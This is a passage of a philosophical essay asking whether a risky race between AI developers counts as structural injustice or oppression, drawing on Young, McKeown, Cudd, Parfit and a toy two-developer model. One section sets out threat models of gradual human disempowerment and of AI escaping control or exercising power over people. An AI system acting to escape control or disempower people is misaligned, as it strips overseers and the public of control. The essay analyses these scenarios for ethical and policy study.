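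The fourth view can explain why the outsiders' position is objectionable even if there is no culprit. But Plainville shows that its defenders need a further reason to call that position an injustice. They might appeal to how the developers obtained their power, or to whether anyone could have brought it under control.

### Who decides about an externality

Economists often describe pollution as an externality. Battistoni's *In the Shadow of Commodification* traces this idea to Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 wrote about a factory whose smoke damaged buildings and dirtied people's clothes. The factory's owner paid for none of this, and Pigou thought the state should tax him. In 1960 Ronald Coase replied that the smoke would do no harm if people didn't choose to live nearby, so both sides cause the damage. He proposed letting people buy and sell the right to pollute. The aim was to reach the amount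 of smoke that would maximise the value of production, which might be well above zero.

Pigou and Coase both treated factory smoke as a problem about prices. Battistoni thinks this leaves out the power that allows some people to harm others for profit. In a conference draft, *Rethinking Domination in the Age of the Externality* (Battistoni, 2023), she compares a factory's workers, who can refuse to work (although poverty may make this very hard), with its neighbours, who can't refuse to breathe. The owner can release smoke without asking the neighbours, and so has the right to pollute by default. They usually need the government's help to take that right away.

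A market in pollution rights might not help the neighbours much. If the law gave them a right to clean air, the factory owner would have to buy it from them. But they might sell it for much less than the smoke would eventually cost them, because they needed the money, did not know the long-term effects or feared that the factory would move elsewhere. People accept dangerous jobs for similar reasons.

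In 1991 a notorious World Bank memo by the economist Lawrence Summers defended the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in low-wage countries. Battistoni thinks the conclusion follows from the usual economic assumptions, and takes this as a reason to question them. Condon, in *The Chicago School's Coasean Incoherence*, summarises Battistoni's criticism of Coase, which is that by dropping Pigou's assumption that pollution is bad, he stopped treating domination as part of the harm of externalities.

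The criticism fits Coase better than Pigou. If an elected parliament taxes smoke, the neighbours have at least some influence over how much smoke the owner produces. But an owner who can afford the tax may go on polluting, and a poor neighbourhood may have little influence over parliament. So even a tax equal to the damage may leave the people who breathe the smoke without any control over it.

### Whether a market can dominate

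Factory owners may say that they have no choice either, because a company that pays for cleaner equipment may lose business to rivals that don't. Battistoni accepts that this pressure is real, though she warns that companies sometimes cite it in bad faith. She thinks capitalists dump waste cheaply because competition forces them to make a profit, not because they are cruel or greedy, and that the market dominates them too.

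Battistoni reports that Pettit compares the market to a force of nature. On this view, if the price of grain rises, no one person has raised it, so nobody dominates a family that can no longer afford bread. Battistoni replies that the family is still subject to other people's choices, even though these affect it indirectly and nobody intends the result. She also thinks relying on markets makes it harder for people to pursue goals they need to share, such as keeping the planet habitable.

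Pettit seems right that a market can't dominate people in the way a master can, because a master can change his mind about how to treat them and a market doesn't make decisions. If being beyond people's control were enough for a force to dominate them, hurricanes would dominate people too.

But someone in the market may still dominate others. Suppose a slave owner is nearly bankrupt and his creditors press him to sell some of the people he owns. The pressure limits his choices, but it doesn't make the enslaved people any freer, because they have no control over his creditors. Similarly, B's haste puts pressure on A without giving the outsiders control over A. A can also still choose to be careful when B is fast, and get 10 instead of 30.

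A competitor might have no choice if slowing down would bankrupt it at once and another company would immediately take its place. It could not then use its power at will, so it would no longer fit Pettit's definition of a dominating power. The outsiders might still be subject to a government that could stop the race, and if they had no influence over that government, it would dominate them. If no government could stop the race, alone or with others, their position would be closer to that of people threatened by a storm, which no one controls.

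### Three types of structural injustice

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young's account of structural injustice pays too little attention to power. In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (McKeown, 2024), she argues that structures give people reasons to act in certain ways without forcing them to, and that powerful people and organisations have more freedom to act differently.

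A landlord can evict a tenant because courts and police will enforce the decision, much as a teacher's grades matter because universities and employers rely on them. Tenants can try to persuade others to withdraw this support, and workers can build their own power by forming a trade union. McKeown distinguishes three types of structural injustice by what people could foresee, what they intended and whether anyone could have put it right.

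| Type | Test | Example | Who is morally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends it, could foresee it or is able to remedy it | Possibly climate change | Nobody |
| Avoidable | It is foreseeable, and someone could remedy it but doesn't | Lack of affordable housing | Those who could remedy it, such as governments and landlords |
| Deliberate | Powerful people or organisations intend it because they benefit, and don't remedy it although they could | Sweatshops | Those who deliberately keep it going, such as clothing companies |

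Bulgan and Gentile explain that McKeown holds ordinary citizens politically rather than morally responsible for structural injustice. This political responsibility requires them to develop the capacity for solidarity.

In Young's story about the housing market, everyone Sandy meets seems to have little choice, which suggests a pure injustice. But McKeown calls the lack of affordable housing avoidable, partly because of Matthew Desmond's research on eviction. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, but only 10% of tenants do. A programme that gave families in the South Bronx legal help between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Desmond also proposes housing vouchers for all low-income families. A government that knows about such remedies and could afford them can't claim that nobody was responsible for Sandy's troubles.

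According to McKeown, clothing companies that use sweatshops actively keep labour cheap by lobbying governments, setting lax standards for their own industry and manipulating consumers. The companies want workers to remain vulnerable so that they can continue to exploit them.

McKeown doubts that there are any pure cases. She suggests climate change as a possible one, because stopping it may require an economy that does not depend on endless growth, which no single company or state could create. But climate change doesn't meet her definition, because scientists have foreseen it for decades. The example also shows a gap in her scheme, because an injustice that people can foresee but nobody can remedy is neither pure nor avoidable.

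In *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, Bufacchi (2024) praises McKeown's work but objects that it leaves "injustice" undefined. McKeown says that structural injustice makes groups vulnerable to domination or oppression. Bufacchi asks who dominates them and who decides whether they are oppressed. McKeown follows Young in linking oppression to unfulfilled potential. Bufacchi objects that this definition would make injustice universal, because he has never met anyone who has fulfilled their potential.

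Bufacchi also thinks McKeown infers domination from power too quickly, since power is only an ability and can be used well or badly. McKeown takes her definition of domination from Thomas Wartenberg, who requires the dominant party to use its power repeatedly and to the other's detriment. The kind master does neither, so he dominates nobody in Wartenberg's sense. The same structure can therefore be unjust on Pettit's definition of domination and acceptable on Wartenberg's.

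Bufacchi also criticises McKeown for relying on the idea of intention without analysing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it, if they foresee it and go ahead anyway. A clothing company that opposes a higher minimum wage wants cheap labour, but it may not intend its workers to be poor. If it would be equally happy to hire rich people who accepted low pay, its workers' poverty might be only a side effect. If it relies on workers being too poor to refuse low pay, their vulnerability is a means to its profits, and the injustice is easier to call deliberate.

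Bufacchi fears that deliberate structural injustice is really personal injustice, because someone causes it on purpose. Bulgan and Gentile report that Rossella De Bernardi and Mara Marin have related doubts. McKeown could reply that one company's malice doesn't explain why its workers have no better jobs to go to. If that company closed, another could exploit them in the same way.

### Which type the race is

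If the original race is an injustice, it is an avoidable one under McKeown's scheme. Neither developer wants a disaster, but both know the odds, and either could reduce the danger by giving up 20. Both are therefore morally responsible. For real AI companies, the classification depends on what they know and can do.

| Change to the race | Type of injustice |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen the danger or stopped it | Pure |
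| People know about the danger, but nobody can reduce it, even by acting together | None of the three |
| The developers can't slow down, but a regulator could make them and doesn't | Avoidable, with the regulator responsible |
| A lobbies against compulsory safety tests so that it can continue to rush | Possibly deliberate |

The race between two well-meaning developers is harder to classify. Neither can reduce the danger alone once the other is hurrying, but together they could remove it. McKeown's treatment of climate change suggests that an injustice may count as pure if nearly everyone would have to cooperate to end it. That reasoning doesn't apply to two developers who could easily contact each other. If they had no way to communicate and no regulator knew about the race, the case would fall into the gap between pure and avoidable injustice, because the developers could still foresee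 the danger.

When A lobbies against safety tests, whether the injustice is deliberate depends on what the injustice is supposed to be. A doesn't want a disaster, so if the disaster is the injustice, A does not intend it. But on the fourth view, the injustice is that A can endanger people who have no control over it. A is lobbying to keep that power, so the injustice would be deliberate.

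## Whether a danger shared by everyone can be oppression

If a race between companies ended in human extinction, it would kill the developers along with everyone else. "Oppression" is a strange word for this danger, because oppression usually involves one group doing well while another does badly, and extinction would leave no group doing well. Young thought that for every oppressed group there is a privileged one. *Groups and Oppression* (2020) likewise defines oppression as an injustice in which one social group is subordinate and another privileged.

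### Cudd's four conditions

The philosopher Ann Cudd gave the clearest list of requirements in her book *Analyzing Oppression* (2006). As Higgins (2019), in *Three Hypotheses for Explaining the So-Called Oppression of Men*, reports them, there are four:

1. Harm: an institutional practice harms people.
2. Social group: those people belong to a group that has an identity apart from this harm.
3. Privilege: another social group benefits from the practice.
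4. Coercion: unjustified coercion or force brings the harm about.

A law that bars women from a profession meets all four conditions. It deprives women of careers, women are a social group with or without the law, men face less competition for the jobs, and the state punishes anyone who disobeys.

Harm can be oppression even if nobody intends it. *Oppression by Choice*, an earlier article (Cudd 1994), reserves the word "oppressor" for people who know the results of what they do, and allows that conscientious people may help to maintain oppression without realising it. But it also denies that people who die in a plane crash are oppressed, and a disaster that kills everyone seems more like the crash than like the law.

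Higgins argues that if gender norms oppressed everyone, they would oppress no one, because oppression is supposed to be an especially grave injustice. This doesn't follow, because an injustice can be graver than other injustices without being worse for some people than for others. If a government knowingly poisoned the whole country's water, including its own, the fact that nobody escaped would not make the crime less grave. Higgins's stronger point is that oppression, as most feminist philosophers use the word, implies an inequality.

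Cudd asks whether there could be oppression from which nobody benefits, and answers that the oppressed are only part of the population and that the rest gain whenever the two groups compete for the same rewards. If employers refuse to hire Black workers, more jobs are left for white workers. This reasoning applies to jobs but not to disasters. In the race between developers A and B, the outsiders' expected loss of 200 doesn't go to anyone else.

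A review of *Analyzing Oppression* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether oppression must benefit the dominant group. It suggests that men might be better off without male domination, which exposes them to a good deal of lethal violence. Prejudice has sometimes harmed the dominant group itself. In the 1960s, for example, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together, so white families lost their pools too. Cudd could reply that white residents still gained from segregation as a whole. Reading the privilege condition this way seems sensible, but the race between developers is still not oppressive unless they already belong to a group that enjoys privileges over the outsiders.

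### Profiting from a danger one shares

A group can benefit from a dangerous practice even if the danger threatens its own members. Suppose a shipowner offers a captain a large bonus to sail an overloaded ship. If the ship sinks, the captain will drown with the passengers. But the captain gets paid for taking the risk, and the passengers get nothing.

The founders, employees and investors of a company that builds dangerous technology may be in the captain's position. They could earn fortunes years before any disaster, and some of them would live out comfortable lives before it happened. Some people may also suffer long before others do. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, notes that many Indigenous groups have already suffered what others fear for humanity as a whole, including mass death, displacement and the destruction of their cultures.

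A and B do not profit in the original race, since each ends up with 30 instead of 50. But suppose that when both hurry, customers get the product early and pay each developer extra for it. Each developer then comes out ahead if the extra payment is more than 20, its expected loss from the disaster. If outsiders bear the whole loss, any extra payment leaves the developers better off. Developers who gained in this way would meet the spirit of Cudd's privilege condition, but two companies are hardly a social group, so a critic would have to say that investors or some wider class of owners benefited.

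The outsiders may not be a social group either, because all they have in common is that they are in danger and aren't competing. They would qualify if the danger fell mainly on, say, one ethnic minority. Cudd's article makes an exception for the working class, which is a group only because of how it is oppressed. But workers' position shapes their daily lives, whereas the outsiders may include farmers, surgeons and millionaires, whose daily lives are very different.

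The coercion condition is easier to meet. Cudd defends a moralised theory of coercion, the kind that counts people as coerced when they lack a choice they ought to have. That plausibly describes outsiders who never had a chance to refuse. Harm is less certain, because the race has an 80% chance of ending without a disaster. In that case the outsiders have suffered only fear and insecurity, and only if they knew about the danger.

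Young's definition of structural injustice is easier to meet, because a threat is enough and the other group only has to be able to dominate. A and B can dominate even when hurrying leaves them worse off. The threat must be systematic, so a single race might not count, but an industry that raced to build each new product would.

| Who would suffer the disaster | Oppression under Cudd's conditions? | Structural injustice under Young's definition? |
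|---|---|---|
| Developers and outsiders | Only if haste earns each developer more than 20 extra, and both sides belong to social groups | Yes, if there are many outsiders and the threat persists |
| Outsiders only | Only if haste earns the developers something extra, and both sides belong to social groups | Yes, on the same terms |
| Developers only | No | No |

Unequal profits could therefore make a race oppressive even if the disaster would kill everyone, but they can't be the main thing wrong with it. If the captain shared the bonus equally with the passengers, no one on board would be privileged, but the passengers could still object that nobody asked them before risking their lives.

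### People who do not exist yet

Perhaps the favoured group is everyone alive today, since we get the new products and later generations get the danger. But this suggestion has a problem, because our choices also affect who will be born.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that must choose between two energy policies, a case that Kumar (2018) discusses in *Risking Future Generations*. The risky policy raises living standards slightly for a century but leaves nuclear waste underground. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born afterwards get an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. Their lives are short but worth living. The policy also changed where their ancestors worked, whom they met and when they had children, so under the safe policy other people would have been born instead. The victims therefore cannot easily complain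 that the risky policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

The problem matters for dangers that take generations to appear, and for the loss of all the people who would have lived if humanity had survived. It doesn't arise for people who are already alive. They would be most of the victims if a race caused a disaster within ten years, and they could complain in the ordinary way.

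Kumar thinks the victims of the risky policy can complain too. He relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to which people act wrongly if they break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He begins with a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver wrongs them both even if neither is hurt, so imposing a risk can be enough to wrong someone. When we ask whether a principle permits such driving, we consider what anyone in a pedestrian's position would have reason to want, rather than the particular pedestrians, whom the driver has never met. Similarly, anyone who lives centuries from now will have reason not to want to die at 40, and this outweighs a slightly higher standard of living for us. The policy wrongs whoever turns out to be in that position, even though a different choice would have put someone else there.

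One might object that the victims will forgive the policy because they will be glad to exist. Kumar replies that even if they cannot wholeheartedly regret the decision, they can still blame the people who made it for caring too little about future generations.

Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, accepts only half of this argument. In an example from David Boonin, Wilma could avoid a raised risk of having a blind child by taking a pill for two months before she conceives. She doesn't bother, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles, who enjoys her life. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different child. Katz agrees that Wilma's choice can be wrong under contractualism. But she wronged Pebbles only if she could not justify the choice to Pebbles in particular, and Pebbles has a strong reason to accept a choice that gave her a good life.

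This objection is serious for anyone who wants to call future people oppressed. Kumar explains well why the risky policy is wrong, but a charge of oppression also needs victims, and Katz disputes their complaint.

Extinction makes the difficulty worse. Kumar concedes in a footnote that if nobody ends up living in the further future, the risky choice was wrong but wronged no one there. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist philosopher, argues that people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle. On her view, causing extinction would wrong living people by killing them early or making them suffer or despair, but would not wrong the people who never got to live. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020), borrowing Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than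 never existing. Possible people might then have some claim on us, though not necessarily one equivalent to the claims of people who already exist.

Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, people who never exist can't be oppressed, because oppression restricts how people live. Future people could be oppressed only if they survive a disaster or are born into a world where human beings no longer have much say.

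### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such a world might come about even if no AI system tried to seize power, because people could still permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. At present these institutions serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on human labour and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than voting does.

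The process could begin when a company replaces some of its staff with AI, which works without rest and is easy to copy. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Managers who check every decision are slower than those who don't, so they stop checking. Students stop training for jobs that may soon disappear, which gives companies another reason to rely on AI. About 60% of American GDP now goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, people will have less to spend, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want. Workers also can't pressure a company by striking if it doesn't need them.

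Governments have similar incentives. They automate their offices to save money and their armies to keep up with other countries. Historically, they have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, which gave them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do today, and its automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

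Culture could change because AI companions are more patient than friends and AI entertainment is cheap. In the past, a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief no matter how much it harmed people.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If people lost their jobs, the state could tax AI profits and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford food.

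In this account, the result can happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues also decline to say whether present institutions are just, so they leave open whether losing control of those institutions would be an injustice as well as a catastrophe.

### Who would benefit

In the early stages, some people would do well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if labour's share of income shrank and governments did not redistribute wealth, most of the gains from growth would go to the owners of capital and land, and other people would find it increasingly hard to catch up by working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines most people delegating their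 decisions to tools from the same two companies, whose owners would gain influence.

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the process would probably stop there. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers will go to owners of capital. The leaders of the main AI companies and of the United States and China would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of these leaders to make a deal. Davidson guesses that a world in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than one in which AI escapes control or a few people gain extreme power.

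If Davidson is right, the hard case mostly disappears, because a small group of owners and officials would be privileged over everyone else. They might meet Cudd's conditions even if none of them had planned to gain this privilege. The disadvantaged group would be people who work for a living, for whom Cudd already makes an exception.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* can reply that companies and governments, more than individuals, will decide what AI is for. An AI system could faithfully pursue a company's growth without serving anyone who works there, including the chief executive, whom the board can replace. This is possible, but the argument would be more convincing with a concrete account of how a few extremely powerful people would fail to notice or prevent their own loss of power.

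Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, and so imagine a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects serious conflict instead. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. But if Jedlička is right about the conflict, it would be harder to say that nobody was at fault. Companies and officials who knowingly defeated attempts to keep people in control would be choosing the outcome, even if they had not intended it before.

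Whether disempowerment can be reversed also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to recover it. Until then, someone may be able to restore their influence but choose not to.

But if the owners eventually lose control too, the only possible beneficiaries would be the AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports Adam Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people: it could actively exercise power over them, make them less able to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Only the first looks much like oppression by AI. Even then, Cudd's conditions would require the AI systems to benefit as a social group, and it is unclear whether they have any interests that would allow them to benefit.

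### Grave without being oppressive

It may be better to say that a danger with no favoured group is not oppression, however terrible it is. Under Cudd's conditions, an arrangement may be oppressive while the owners of AI prosper at everyone else's expense. The awkward consequence of this view is that the arrangement stops being oppressive if the owners then lose everything too, although this leaves some people worse off and nobody better off.

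Egalitarians face the same puzzle. If equality is valuable, blinding everyone who can see would seem to improve things in one respect, because it would remove an inequality between them and the blind. The usual reply is that it would still be dreadful. Likewise, when the owners of AI lose their privileges, other people lose one complaint against them, but they can still object that the owners ignored the danger and that they themselves have no control over their lives.

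Alternatively, we could drop the privilege condition and count any group as oppressed if a social practice seriously harms it through unjustified coercion. The outsiders in the original race could then be oppressed by developers who also suffer. But calling a group oppressed would no longer imply that another group benefits from its misery, which is what the women's and civil rights movements have mostly used the word to mean.

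The distinction also affects what people should do. If a few owners are profiting from a danger that everyone shares, a tax on their profits would reduce their privilege and might slow them down a little, but it would not remove the danger if they kept racing for other reasons. Compulsory safety tests might make everyone safer while leaving the owners as rich as before.

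## Whether competitors could act otherwise, and what they owe

A company in a dangerous race can defend itself by saying that if it stopped, someone else would take its place. This defense combines a prediction about its rivals with a moral claim that their conduct would excuse its own. The prediction may be false, and even if it is true, the company may still owe something to the people it endangers.

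### "If we stop, someone else will do it"

In the race between developers A and B, B will rush whatever A does, but B won't also cause the harm that A would have caused by rushing. If A alone becomes careful, the outsiders' expected loss falls from 200 to 100, while A loses only 20. B gains 40 because it wins customers from A and faces a smaller risk of disaster. A may hate helping its rival, but its care still makes the outsiders safer.

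This assumes that B would keep adding 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A real rival might hire A's engineers, win over A's investors and take more risks, or it might relax because nobody was close behind. Suppose that when A is careful, B adds 10 + x points instead of 10, and still takes 80 of the market. The outsiders' expected loss is then 100 + 10x. A is left with 10 − x, compared with 30 if both are fast, so it loses 20 + x by being careful.

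| B's response to A's care | Outsiders' expected loss | What outsiders save | What A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points less | 50 | 150 | 15 |
| Does not change | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Adds 5 points more | 150 | 50 | 25 |
| Adds 10 points more | 200 | 0 | 30 |
| Adds 15 points more | 250 | −50 | 35 |

A's care is useless only if B adds at least 10 extra points. In Gan's model of AI companies, rivals instead slow down partway too, as in the first row.

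A will rarely know how B would respond. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would add 10 extra points and a 30% chance that B would not change. By taking care, A would then save the outsiders 30 on average and give up 27, so even a rather pessimistic A would do slightly more good than it lost. A also has a motive to be too pessimistic, because being more certain that B would take its place gives it a better excuse.

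Comparing the two sums in this way may understate what A owes, since it treats care as a kind of donation rather than an obligation. Drivers, for example, owe it to children to slow down near a school. People are usually obliged to give up more to avoid endangering others than to rescue them, so A may owe the outsiders care even if it costs A somewhat more than they save.

If B really would make up for all of A's care, A would give up 30 without making the outsiders any better off. Even then, it might be wrong for A to join in. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, because the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to acquit them both. Parfit concluded that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong because it is one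 of a set of acts that together harm someone.

The killers would have lost nothing by holding their fire, whereas A would lose a lot by stopping alone and achieve nothing. Like the doctors Slice and Patch, A can say that doing its part alone would help nobody, but this excuses only its refusal to stop alone. A can still tell B that it will stop if B does, support a law that would bind them both, and warn the outsiders. These steps should cost far less than 30. A company that refuses to take them, or lobbies against the law, can't blame its rivals for that choice.

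A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also argue that the race is safer if it takes part. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that a simple comparison of outcomes leaves out the important fact that George would be doing the work himself, against his deepest convictions.

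A company probably has no convictions of that kind, so outcomes may matter more. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to win, and that only the winner's product can cause a disaster, with a 10% chance if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins. The overall chance of disaster is 15% if A competes and 20% if it doesn't, so A reduces the outsiders' expected loss by 50 by competing. But if competition from A leads B to cut its precautions and raises the chance of disaster from B's product to 30%, the overall chance is 20% and the benefit disappears. A company that joins a race to make it safer therefore has to consider how much its entry will lead its rivals to cut precautions.

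### Contributions too small to notice

A race also depends on engineers, investors and customers, each of whom can say more plausibly than A or B that their contribution makes no difference.

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that very slightly turns up the current for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers were acting just as wrongly as before, because together they inflict terrible pain.

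Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), tried to explain such cases without appealing to what a group does together. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order, so a customer who doesn't know whether theirs will do so should expect, on average, to cause one chicken's suffering. Kagan thought the torturers' case must work the same way, because if a thousand tiny increases take a victim from comfort to agony, at least one must make a difference the victim could report.

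Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there may be no such increase, just as there may be no single hair whose loss makes a man bald. Nefsky also doubted that the average is always a good guide when there is a threshold, because people may have reason to think they are nowhere near it.

Both points matter inside a company. Suppose A employs 1,000 engineers and will become careful if at least 100 of them refuse to work on a rushed product. If B stays fast, A's change would save the outsiders 100. One engineer's refusal is decisive only if exactly 99 of the others refuse. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of that is one in 1,000, so each refusal saves the outsiders 0.1 on average, which is one engineer's equal share of the 100. But if hardly anyone at A has ever refused anything, the chance may be one in a billion,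 and on Kagan's reasoning the engineer has almost no reason to refuse.

Nefsky later argued, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it, provided the outcome could still fail to happen because too few people act that way. On this view, the engineer has a reason to refuse as long as it is unsettled whether 100 people will. That reason disappears once it is clear that only three will, and then the engineer can do more by talking to colleagues than by refusing alone.

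### Responsibility without blame

Young's account of responsibility also emphasises getting other people to act. She contrasts it with what she calls the liability model, which courts use. Under that model, we hold someone responsible by showing that they caused a harm, usually voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. We look back at an event that disturbed an otherwise acceptable state of affairs, and if we find one suspect guilty, we usually clear the others. Young thinks we still need this model. For example, she says landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and punishment.

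But Young thinks nobody in particular is to blame for the general shortage of affordable housing that leaves Sandy close to homelessness. She proposes that everyone whose actions help to keep the process going has a "political responsibility" for it. This includes people who have followed all the accepted rules, because those rules may be part of the problem. The responsibility concerns what people should do next, and they can fulfil it only by joining with others, often to change what a government does. Victims share it, and should often take the lead, since they have the most at stake and may understand the problem best. Young also separates responsibility from blame because people who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, just when they need to cooperate.

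The liability model already covers A and B, which know the odds and choose to hurry. Young's model is more useful for the people around them. It invites the objection that nearly everyone becomes responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that people should give priority to serious and widespread violations of basic rights, and can then consider their own position in four respects:

- Connection is the link between a person's own actions and the injustice. A pension fund that owns shares in A is connected to the race, and so is a customer who always switches to the newest product.
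- Power is the ability to influence the process. A regulator or a company that sells essential computer chips has more of it than a customer does.
- Privilege means benefiting from the process. A rich shareholder may have little power over A but could accept lower profits without hardship.
- Interest is what a person stands to gain or lose from change. The outsiders have the strongest interest in slowing the race.

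Young noticed that the people with the most power often have the strongest interest in keeping things as they are. She concluded that less powerful people have to pressure them.

These considerations help people choose among causes, but don't determine how much they have to do. A nurse whose pension is invested in A is connected to the race and profits from it slightly, but has almost no power over it. One letter to the fund may or may not be enough. Young leaves such choices to people's judgment, but she also says that responsibility, unlike duty, aims at a result, so someone can obey every moral rule and still not have met their responsibility. But the result depends on thousands of other people, and it would be odd if a campaigner who worked for years and lost had done less to meet their responsibility than a neighbour who signed one successful petition.

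In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objects to a different part of the theory. Suppose a fund manager has a responsibility this year to press A for better safety tests, and does nothing. Nussbaum thinks that by next year the manager is to blame. If responsibility is only forward-looking, the manager gets another chance to act each year and never has to answer for the years of inaction. Young's book allows us to criticise people who don't act, but not to blame them. It's hard to see why we shouldn't also blame a powerful person who has ignored a danger for ten years.

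Other philosophers have put blame back into the theory. According to *Structural Responsibility* (Marin 2024), Alasia Nuti would blame powerful agents such as states for structural injustice, because they can influence it, but not ordinary individuals, who have almost no effect on it. Catherine Lu would blame everyone who contributes to it and then fails to meet their responsibility. Nuti's division seems to fit a race between a few companies better, because those companies and their governments have most of the knowledge and power.

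Marin also criticizes Young for describing injustice in terms of people's positions but mostly ignoring those positions when discussing what to do about it. In Young's account, people act as citizens who discuss and persuade, which they can do from any position. Marin thinks a position can give people a more specific kind of power, because others interpret their actions in light of it. One of Young's examples is a student campaign against sweatshops in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which persuaded universities to support groups that monitor factories. Marin points out that people listened partly because they considered the campaigners, as college students, respectable and knowledgeable.

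Marin therefore argues that people have a responsibility to use their positions to disrupt the unjust arrangement. Marin's main example is the 1970s campaign that demanded wages for housework. In a race, an insurer could refuse to cover a company, or an auditor could refuse to approve its tests.

Two events in the AI industry illustrate the difference. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. This was the kind of public appeal that Young had in mind. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI postponed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers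 had raised security concerns. The researchers used their position inside the company, as Marin recommends, and got a definite result, but it was a delay to one model and happened only because their managers agreed. Employees who push harder may lose their jobs and the influence that came with them.

### What experts expected, and whom they thought responsible

Blame depends partly on what people could have known and done. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence on both. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study. They gave ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. They rated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more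 than $100 billion.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave it an average severity of 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%).

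The experts also considered a future in which people took practical precautions. In that case, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competition was not among those five, but like every other risk, it stayed above 5%. So the experts thought people could make races much less dangerous, which is a reason not to treat the harm as mere bad luck.

They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave the most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers point out that this weakens the incentive to act, because the people who could reduce the danger are not the ones most exposed to it. The outsiders in the two-developer race are in the same position as AI users and the public.

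The percentages are averages of experts' personal judgments, and the researchers caution that they aren't calibrated frequencies. A narrow interval would show that the average was stable, but the experts could still all be wrong. They may also have imagined very different disasters, since a financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths both count as catastrophes. Competition does most of its damage by making other risks worse, so adding its 16.6% to the figures for those risks would count some of the same harm twice.

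A high responsibility rating doesn't show that the experts blamed anyone, because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of being able to address a risk, being obliged to, and having causal influence over it. Some of the experts may also work for organisations with an interest in the answers.

The exact figure matters less than the warning when judging what companies have done. A developer can dispute the odds, but it can't plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen the danger after hundreds of specialists have described it.

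### Companies that slowed down

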